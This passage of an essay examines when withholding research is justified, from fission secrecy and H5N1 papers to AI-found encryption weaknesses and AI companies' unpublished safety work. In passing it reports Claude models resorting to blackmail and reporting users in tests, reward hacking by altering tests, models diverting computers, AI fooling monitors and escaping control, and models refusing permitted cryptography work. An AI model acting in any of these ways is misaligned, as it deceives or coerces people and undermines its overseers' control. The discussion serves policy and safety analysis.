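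The New York physicists then released their papers. On 22 April the Paris group estimated in *Nature* that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons (the modern figure is about 2.4). Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German government about uranium, and officials in Berlin first met to discuss it by the end of April.

One laboratory's refusal was enough to end the pact, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But Joliot-Curie's silence might not have gained much time, because three groups found the neutrons that spring, and the Germans, who had discovered fission, could have looked for them too.

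Szilard had more success a year later, when he tried to keep a single measurement secret. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which was cheap, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured graphite's absorption and found it low enough for a reactor to be plausible. Szilard had asked manufacturers about traces of boron, a strong absorber, so the team knew it needed unusually pure graphite. He urged Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi thought this was absurd but gave way when George Pegram, a dean at Columbia University, took Szilard's side.

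In January 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbed neutrons. He got a much higher absorption, probably because of impurities, and concluded that graphite wouldn't work as a moderator. The German project came to rely on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and Allied bombers later attacked.

People still disagree about how much this mattered. The physicist Hans Bethe, among others, thought Bothe's mistake, which Fermi's paper could have exposed, had kept Germany from its best route to a reactor. The historian Mark Walker points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities in 1941. In Walker's account, army officials understood that purer graphite would work but thought it too expensive while they could get heavy water from Norway.

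If Walker is right, secrecy made less difference, though a published American measurement would still have been an argument for paying. The German army also gave up control of the project in 1942 because it didn't expect a weapon in time to affect the war, and a better choice of material might not have changed that. So keeping the measurement secret probably didn't avert a disaster, though it may have.

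Withholding the measurement did the Americans little harm, because the people best able to use it already had it. Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942. From 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit also screened fission papers for American journals. Authors whose papers it held back could publish them after the war with the original dates of receipt, which preserved their claim to priority.

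Readers could notice the missing papers, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later supplied much of the unpublished research.

### Bird flu, 2011–12

H5N1 bird flu rarely spread between people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two US-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

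In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board wanted the government to pass the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

Nobody managed to set up that system. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and how to keep them from passing the details on. American export controls exempt openly published research, but could apply to details shared with only some foreign laboratories. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that restricted sharing wasn't practical in the time available and recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

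The board reversed itself in March, voting unanimously to support publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that, contrary to what many people believed, ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members had also heard more about the benefits, for example that laboratories tracking outbreaks could look for the mutations in wild viruses. Both papers were published by the end of June.

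The results were never very secret. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and other flu laboratories knew the basic techniques. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers, but this reveals little about whether withholding them was useful, since the delay lasted only six months and an attacker would also have needed a good laboratory.

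A more basic problem with the board's original request was that it named no event after which publication would be safe. Better vaccines would make it safer, but they might take decades, and the people developing them could use the details in the meantime. Many critics also feared a laboratory accident more than a terrorist reading *Science*. Withholding the papers did nothing to prevent accidents. The researchers addressed that risk with a voluntary pause in the experiments, which they announced in January 2012 and which lasted a year.

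### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper from the start but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released the model in stages, with 124 million adjustable weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

Anyone who had read the paper and could pay for the computing could build a copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, had trained one by June and announced that he would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. In August the two students at Brown released theirs, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. Leahy's decision therefore delayed the release of a copy by at most two months, and probably less,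 because his turned out to be weaker than the original.

The last stage of the release evidently added little danger. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it.

The critics were right about GPT-2 itself. The danger was vague, students could reproduce the model within months, and little happened when they did. OpenAI's better argument was that laboratories should practise caution before they had something dangerous. It's hard to say how well the practice worked. The following year, OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and gave people access through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and charge users.

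### Encryption, December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem very hard to solve. RSA, like Cocks's system at GCHQ, depends on the difficulty of factoring. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the default in modern browsers and phones, depends on the difficulty of reversing a calculation with points on a curve. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Sabin and Olson (2026) explain in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that people trust most encryption simply because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

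On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also listed several older methods to find and remove. Eight technology companies backed the call the same day.

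Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but the American post-quantum standards don't have them. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms or say how much weaker these are, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

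### A public warning about a secret method

The warning shows that a laboratory can announce a danger without publishing how to cause it. System operators didn't need the method, because the replacement was already available and relies on different mathematics. But in the flu case, some of the people working on defences needed the details that the board wanted to remove.

But readers could infer more from the warning than it stated. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger curve might still work as a stopgap. Another clue came out before the warning. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief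 research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption, and had listed the fields to avoid.

This leak is hard to prevent, because administrators with thousands of systems want to know which to replace first, and attackers can learn from the answer where to look. A rival laboratory could then use its own models to search for an attack on those curves. The laboratory would still have to find the method, so the warning reveals much less than a paper would, but it probably shortens the search.

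Vagueness also caused harm. Officials and companies seemed to disagree about how serious the problem was, and bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to clear up the confusion. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and take important systems down.

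Some of the confusion was about the word "broken". The best published method for breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. If a new method needed only 2^100, it would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. Yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. The claims that the discoveries were serious and that nobody's bank account was in danger could therefore both be true.

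Outsiders had to take this on trust. When Google's researchers withheld their quantum circuits in March, they published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits worked. OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing comparable. NIST (2026), the agency that sets American civilian encryption standards, said it was confident in the post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's reported research. But as Soghoian notes, NIST seems to have been referring to a separate paper that Anthropic had published on 30 November, not to the secret findings.

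The best evidence from outside the companies came from people the government had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. So restricted sharing allowed some checking. It is harder to know whether the discovery was new. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses, and Whitehouse's centre is part of GCHQ, which once kept public-key encryption secret for over two decades.

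### If two laboratories found it, a third could

OpenAI and Anthropic were working separately, which makes the method harder to keep secret. If five laboratories with comparable models look for such a weakness, and each has a 50% chance of finding one within a year, the chance that all five fail is about 3%.

The two discoveries weren't fully independent, since the companies train similar models on much the same published mathematics. But a third laboratory would have the same advantages. The joint statement leaves open whether the companies found the same weakness. If they found different ones, more may remain to be found, and keeping any one method secret protects less.

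How long the secret lasts depends mainly on when other laboratories have good enough models. A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who puts the lag at six to nine months, and himself guesses about twelve months.

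Anthropic reportedly stopped its work on code-breaking in October, so its findings are presumably at least that old. A laboratory three months behind would catch up around January 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still upgrading. One twelve months behind would catch up in autumn 2027, after those two had finished but probably before many hospitals and small businesses had. In either case, secrecy gives the quickest organisations a head start but can't protect the slowest, or any messages that someone has already recorded and is keeping until they can be decrypted.

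### From withholding results to pausing research

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption, in talks that began in the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration wanted more than silence about the findings and asked them to pause this work. VandeHei wasn't sure whether all three had, but Reuters' sources said they had.

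In 1939 Szilard could only ask physicists to withhold fission results, and one refusal ended his pact. The NSA seems to have got agreement from every laboratory it approached, and people who want a wider pause noticed its success. Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who led MIRI when it adopted its secrecy policy, as saying that "it turns out that we can regulate math".

The case for the pause depends on how the method would reach an attacker. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work. If theft is the main danger, it makes sense to leave the work undone, though a thief who stole the model itself could then do the work. If the main danger is that someone else discovers the method, a pause leaves defenders knowing less about what will break and when. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, which makes independent discovery look at least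 as serious a danger as theft. Mowshowitz thinks a pause gains between a few months and a year or two, and would accept one if the consequences of a break were bad enough.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her approvingly in a statement they released while, according to Reuters, their own research was on hold.

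According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from reading their own results. It was unclear whether any of this would become binding. The NSA denied wanting to slow technological progress.

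Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic banned customers from using its models to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on one of its models, but conceded that they might block harmless work, including the design of new encryption and some number theory. The percentage is small mainly because few users are cryptographers. Grubbs, a cryptographer himself, says that models were already refusing to give colleagues help they would have given weeks earlier. He worries more that independent research in the field will wither and leave the NSA in charge of it.

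His complaint shows how a safety measure can expand. Keeping one method secret withholds a single result, which outsiders don't need in order to switch to safer encryption, but restricting the tools prevents them from finding new results, including better defences. It's too early to know whether either measure has averted any harm.

### When withholding is easiest to defend

The cases differ in how clearly anyone could describe the danger, what the extra time was for, and how many others could find the result.

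| Result | Danger | Use of the extra time | Who else could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | A possible bomb | No agreed plan | Several laboratories, within weeks |
| Graphite measurement, 1940 | A route to a reactor and then a bomb | Building one before Germany did | A few laboratories, one of which got it wrong |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | A pandemic | Vaccines and surveillance, with no end date | Well-equipped flu laboratories |
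| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake text of many kinds | Studying misuse and detection | Anyone with about $50,000 |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Attacks on particular algorithms | Switching to existing standards | Laboratories with comparable models |

Withholding a result is easiest to defend when the danger is specific, a remedy is under way but needs time, and few groups can rediscover the result. The graphite measurement and the encryption weaknesses come closest to meeting all three conditions. More groups may soon be able to rediscover the encryption weaknesses, as more laboratories build models of the same strength.

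In both cases, secrecy also did little to slow the remedy. Fermi and Szilard had made the graphite measurement themselves, and administrators could replace their encryption without knowing how to break it. The H5N1 request would have slowed the remedy, and much of the effort in early 2012 went into looking for a way to avoid that delay.

Five decisions are a small sample, and an unusual one, because people remember them for the arguments they caused.

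### Do alignment results meet these conditions?

A trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards justifies a short delay in publication if the developer can still fix the weakness, but not a long delay, since other people may well find the same trick.

A harder case would be the discovery that AI models can reliably fool a monitoring method that several companies depend on. Following the encryption example, the researchers could tell the companies first, then warn everyone that the method is unsafe, without revealing how to fool it. But a replacement might not be ready. Cryptographers had spent years developing and testing post-quantum standards before anyone urgently needed them, whereas alignment researchers would still have to invent a better monitor, and to do that they would want to know exactly how the old one failed.

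General training methods such as RLHF fit the conditions badly. The feared harm is that advanced AI arrives some weeks earlier, which is hard to tie to one paper, and several companies could find such a method themselves. There is also no plan that sets a date after which publication would be safe, as there is for the move to new encryption.

MIRI's theoretical work was the opposite in one respect, since few others were pursuing the same ideas and the secret might have lasted. But Soares couldn't say which insights would turn out to be dangerous, only that some might be, as with probability theory. A researcher in his position could reply that the danger is specific. We could lose control of a very powerful AI, and the remedy is alignment, which needs as much time as it can get. That is a good reason to withhold a result that would only make AI systems stronger, but a poor reason to withhold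 one that would help align them, because such a result is part of the remedy.

So probably only a small minority of alignment results meet all the conditions. The best candidates are discoveries that safety researchers make by accident and that have little use for safety, such as a much cheaper way to train a model. The field loses almost nothing when these are withheld. The next best candidates are specific flaws in deployed systems, provided that they are withheld only temporarily.

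Rediscovery is also getting easier as AI models take over more of the searching. A theoretical result that only one group was likely to reach in 2018 may now be within reach of anyone who asks a strong model the right question. An author who is withholding something could use this as a test, by putting the bare question to each new public model without hinting at the answer. If a model produces the result, the secret no longer protects anyone. (The company that runs the model may keep a record of the question, so it would be safer to use one that runs on the author's own computer.)

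## Safety research that AI companies keep to themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also do much of the research on making them safe, and they don't publish all of it. A 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, calls it "safety hoarding" when a company keeps important safety research to itself for commercial reasons. Its author, then in a training programme for alignment researchers, had collected accounts from current and former employees, and was confident that the leading companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why.

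A result that a company hoards is as useless to outside researchers as one that MIRI withheld out of fear. But companies have large models and the computing power to study them, so outsiders are less likely to be able to reproduce a company's unpublished findings.

### What a company can gain

Business customers pay for reliability, and many safety problems look to them like ordinary defects. In reward hacking, for example, a model gets a good score without doing the task, perhaps by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass. A company that fixed this would have a better product, and publishing the fix would improve its rivals' products too. Unpublished safety methods could also help a company later, if governments tighten the rules or the public becomes more worried about AI, because it could meet the new demands sooner than its competitors.

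A commenter on the essay doubted that this applies to catastrophic risks. If one supplier's model makes a global disaster slightly more likely, everyone bears that risk, and the customer's own share is too small to influence a purchase, as with greenhouse gases. A customer who did care about humanity as a whole would want the supplier to publish, because that would also reduce the risk from other companies' models. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap. A model that diverts its owner's computers to unauthorised tasks wastes money, and it may also be a warning of something worse. The commenter agreed with the example. Companies are probably most tempted to keep methods secret when those methods fix faults that customers notice, since a theoretical result about future systems does little to help sales.

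Companies also have reason to withhold results that could bring bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests, its Claude models had resorted to blackmail and had contacted the authorities about users they believed were doing wrong. One reader of the essay said Anthropic was the only company openly publishing such research, and was sad to see newspapers vilify Claude. Another thought Anthropic had presented the reporting of users as a feature, though its document on the model listed such behaviour among "concerning extremes". Whichever reader was right, executives at other companies could see that publishing the results had brought Anthropic bad press.

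A company may also hide a method because it works but costs too much. Suppose a developer finds a way to catch most of a model's deceptive answers, but using it would double the cost of running the model. If the developer publishes the method, critics will ask why it doesn't use it, and it can avoid that question by staying silent. Keeping such a method secret is especially wasteful because a hospital might gladly pay the doubled cost, and an outside researcher might find a cheaper version.

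The essay also lists possible benefits of hoarding. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". An embarrassing but limited failure like this may build support for regulation, and it might not have happened if xAI had used other companies' safety research. Hoarding may also force each company to hire its own safety team, which would understand its methods better and leave fewer people to work on capabilities. But a company hires such a team only if customers or regulators insist on safety, and otherwise it can do without the research. When several companies do hire teams, those teams will spend their time repeating one another's work.

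### Reasons that have nothing to do with profit

According to the essay, most safety research probably goes unpublished for innocent reasons. A team that has found a fault in a model wants to fix it before the next release, and may never write a paper about it. Companies also set a high standard for what they publish. Much of the work is engineering, such as small improvements to a known filter, and researchers may not think these are worth writing up, even if fifty of them together make a system much safer.

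Some results are hazardous, such as a working method for getting past the safeguards of a model already in use. Others are too preliminary and might cause a false alarm. A commenter estimated that a large share of the companies' safety research is on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. The commenter said this work is also quite useful for making AI systems more capable, so companies would probably not want to publish it by default.

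That last example shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. A company might withhold a dual-use method because it fears that faster progress would be dangerous, and then use the method to speed up its own progress. Even if the fear is sincere, the secrecy then limits the danger only at other companies.

### What employees report

Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work "isn't published". He thought the company should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk (risk to humanity's survival).

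Both accounts may be true. French-Owen was describing a company that focused mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Gao was describing the smaller body of work on more extreme dangers. A company could publish most of its work on extreme dangers but little of its work on practical problems.

The accounts of pressure are harder to reconcile. Gao did not feel that the company discouraged his work, but he warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback and that an average colleague might feel differently. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher told the essay's author that approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. OpenAI set up its Superalignment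 team, since disbanded, to work on controlling systems more capable than people. Another former employee said the team had mostly been free to publish.

Whether employees meet resistance to publishing safety research seems to depend on the team, the year and the subject. The evidence comes from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, whom the essay's author found partly through personal contacts. It is enough to show that some employees met resistance, but not how often that resistance kept a useful result from being published.

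In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that three former scientists described a reluctance to release work that might help competitors or show the weaknesses of Gemini, Google's main AI model. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing that against its strategic and competitive interests.

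The rules were not aimed at safety research in particular. A six-month delay adds up when companies depend on each other's results. Suppose a line of research takes six steps, and two companies take turns, each embargoing its results for six months. The work changes hands five times, so the companies spend two and a half years waiting. If one company did all the work, outsiders would be only six months behind it.

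Anthropic's researchers gave the most favorable account of their employer. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher similarly said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish", but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The essay's author had the impression that Anthropic also considered dual-use risks and commercial drawbacks, but leaned towards publishing. Both researchers still worked at Anthropic, so they may have viewed its policy favorably or had reason to describe it that way.

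All three companies have published important safety work, including findings that reflected badly on them. But AI research in general has become more secretive. Technology companies used to attract academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT's success, the leading firms began asking employees to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. A study covered in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) found that the industry withholds key information.

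### Crash data as a private asset

Self-driving car companies rarely share their records of crashes and near-crashes, and AI companies may treat their safety research the same way when safety becomes what they sell. The crash records are valuable because a car that has driven a million miles on sunny roads has learned little about rare hazards, such as a mattress in the fast lane. If companies pooled these records, every company's cars could learn from each accident.

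*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve employees of self-driving-car companies who worked with crash data, to find out why companies don't share it. The employees regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage, not as something the public should have. One called data "the new gold", because whoever has it can develop solutions and reach the market first. The interviewees also worried that a dataset would reveal how their company built its models, since engineers label and organise data to suit a particular system. Some found it difficult to get data even from other teams in their own company.

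The waste was visible on public roads. One interviewee remarked on how many autonomous cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over".

Twelve people are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and the comparison with AI companies is loose. A self-driving-car company can't sell rides until it persuades regulators that its cars are safe, so its safety knowledge is nearly its whole business. A chatbot company can release a product first and improve its safety later. As long as it can, it has less reason to keep safety research secret. If governments start requiring proof of safety before release, as many people in AI safety want, AI companies will be in much the same position as the car companies and will be more tempted to keep their safety research secret.

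The essay on closed-door research also cites an older case from the car industry. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but did not recall the cars until about ten years later. It eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. This was worse than withholding a remedy, because the company hid a danger from the people exposed to it. AI companies could withhold remedies or hide dangers, and a rule that protects trade secrets should not protect both.

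### More than half had no paper of their own

In July 2026 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues posted a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* quotes at length from Celina Zhao's article about the study in *Science*. Ioannidis had also examined biotechnology start-ups. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be fraudulent, had no peer-reviewed studies.

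The team found 2,077 papers and preprints on which a company's researcher was the first or last author, the positions that usually go to the people who did most of the work or led it. More than half of the companies had none, and together the companies produced about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. The top 5% of companies, about 16, received over 90% of the citations, with nearly 40% going to OpenAI alone. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers.

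These figures are weaker evidence that companies withhold safety research than they may seem. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, which are now the usual way for AI companies to announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, calls this the "blogification" of research. The study also left out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and did not separate safety research from other research. Some companies may have published nothing because they had no findings to report, such as a company that makes scheduling software with somebody else's model.

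The essay on closed-door research proposes a better test, which is to track how often the leading companies publish safety papers compared with other papers. If safety papers became rarer while the safety teams grew, we could reasonably suspect the companies of hoarding results, though lack of time could also explain the pattern. Ghosh thinks it matters little whether work appears in a journal or on a blog, as long as the company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify it and build on it.

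### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

When AI companies keep safety research to themselves, outsiders lose access to methods they could use. Companies can also withhold the evidence outsiders would need to criticise them, and this became an open dispute in 2026.

Selective publication can mislead even when every published result is true. Suppose a model fails four of the 20 safety tests a company runs on it, a failure rate of 20%. If the company publishes all 16 passes but only one failure, readers will see one failure in 17 tests, or about 6%. Former DeepMind scientists described a practice that could have this effect. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It is surprising that a company would withhold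 evidence of a competitor's weaknesses. Perhaps DeepMind didn't want OpenAI to publish similar work about Google's models, but if rivals don't publish each other's weaknesses, the public loses criticism from the companies best equipped to provide it.

Outside evaluators are supposed to fill this gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The two companies were preparing to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much more than its customers do. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, based on two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what these evaluators could publish.

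The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

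Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

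Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is reasonable if the trial period is short, since a newcomer may misread a result or reveal a secret by accident. But a company with the right to approve a report can also block it. A new evaluator also has the most to lose from offending the company, because it has no reputation yet and wants to be invited back. OpenAI's rule seems better for readers, because a marked gap in a report at least shows them that something is missing, and they can press for an explanation.

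Neither rule settles the hardest cases, where the secret is also evidence about the risk. A person with experience of earlier reviews told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a model may score well on a test of honesty either because it is honest or because its training included very similar tests. An evaluator has to know what was in the training data to tell which, and the company may regard that as one of its most valuable secrets. If the company removes that information from the report, readers see the good score without the reason to doubt it.

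### Is secret development itself unsafe?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, argued more broadly against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI here means a system that can match the best people at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo expected the first company to build one to keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

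If each person who examines a safety plan has an independent 2% chance of noticing its fatal flaw, the chance that at least one notices is about 45% with 30 people and over 99% with 300. People inside the company know more about the system, but they share an employer, a deadline and probably a theory of what could go wrong, so they may all miss the same flaw.

Kokotajlo also worried that if nobody outside knows what a system can do or what goals its makers have given it, a few people could use it to gain control over everyone else. He had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but came to think they would race about as hard as they could anyway. In 2026, researchers used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption, which shows that what a company can do in private may already matter to people who have never heard of the company.

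His argument allows companies to keep some things secret. Outsiders can judge whether a system is under control without its weights or training recipe, as long as they know what it can do, what its makers want it to do, and why its makers believe it will. This also partly addresses a concern of Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Zhao interviewed. She fears that AI research speeds up the arrival of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret. Publishing a test result would speed up their arrival less than publishing a training method.

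AI companies argue for trade secrets partly because patents protect their research poorly. A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling it. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told Zhao that AI companies have learned they often gain little from disclosure. The usual example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays to use those patents, and Google's competitors have built enormous businesses on the idea. If companies had to give away every advance, they would have less reason to pay for research, including research on safety.

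A company that considers itself the most careful can also argue that its lead is good for the world, because a careless rival would do worse in its place. The essay on closed-door research rejects a version of this argument. Careless companies that are denied a safety method still operate without it, at least until the law requires something like it.

On balance, the argument for trade secrets is strong for methods that make models more capable, which safety researchers have their own reasons not to want spread. It is weaker for methods that only make models safer. It is weakest for bad news about a model, because a rival could advertise that Gemini failed a test but couldn't use that fact to build anything.

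### Four ways to get the research out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up in 2023, exists partly to help them share safety information. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Forum to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Company lawyers may find this arrangement attractive because sharing a finding with three competitors is less embarrassing than sharing it with the press.

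But the public description covers problems, not how to fix them. A company that discovers its model can act on its own in dangerous ways apparently has to warn the others, but it doesn't appear to have to tell them how it fixed the fault. The companies did not publish the full agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was binding. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some industry bodies are powerful and others are an easy way to get good publicity, and asked about the Forum's budget, its staff and whom they answered to. The essay's author admitted recommending the Forum based mainly on its own announcements.

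In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two members had nearly agreed to test each other's AI systems. Such tests would give each company criticism from experts with no wish to flatter it. University researchers would benefit only if the companies also published the results.

Confidential audits have made more progress, though not in the form the essay proposed, in which outsiders would inspect a company's unpublished safety research and certify that the company was releasing what mattered. The embedded evaluators of 2026 mainly assess models and their risks. Anthropic named its first in September: Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, which are known for testing advanced models. Mowshowitz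 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September.

Money and access can also bias an evaluator's judgement without any censorship. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close staff and funding links between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had just published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the group's own independence standard can't deal with an evaluator who softens a report for fear of losing future access. A company could reduce this fear by letting someone else choose its evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI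 currently choose their own.

A confidential audit, even a fully independent one, can catch a particular company's mistakes but does much less to help the field learn how to audit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can sign off on accounts in private because everyone agrees on what accounts should contain. An AI auditor has to invent part of the method, and other researchers can't improve that method if they never see it applied.

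Quick research notes are the easiest remedy. A team that has no time for a paper can post three pages and a graph, as MIRI's commenters had suggested years earlier. Notes also give small engineering results a place to be published. The "blogification" that Ghosh described in 2026 shows that companies have widely adopted the format, at least for announcing products. But notes don't help when the legal department blocks publication, and a short post that leaves out the code may be mainly advertising.

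A legal duty to publish could overcome companies' commercial motive for secrecy. It would also reduce the disadvantage of disclosing bad results, since every company would have to disclose them. But the duty would be hard to define. Companies could avoid it by relabeling safety research as capabilities research, or by doing less safety research. The law would also have to exempt hazardous results, and companies would be quick to claim that exemption.

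A California statute that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not their safety techniques. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed and explain why. When Reuters reported on the evaluators in October, there was still no legislation on independent reviews.

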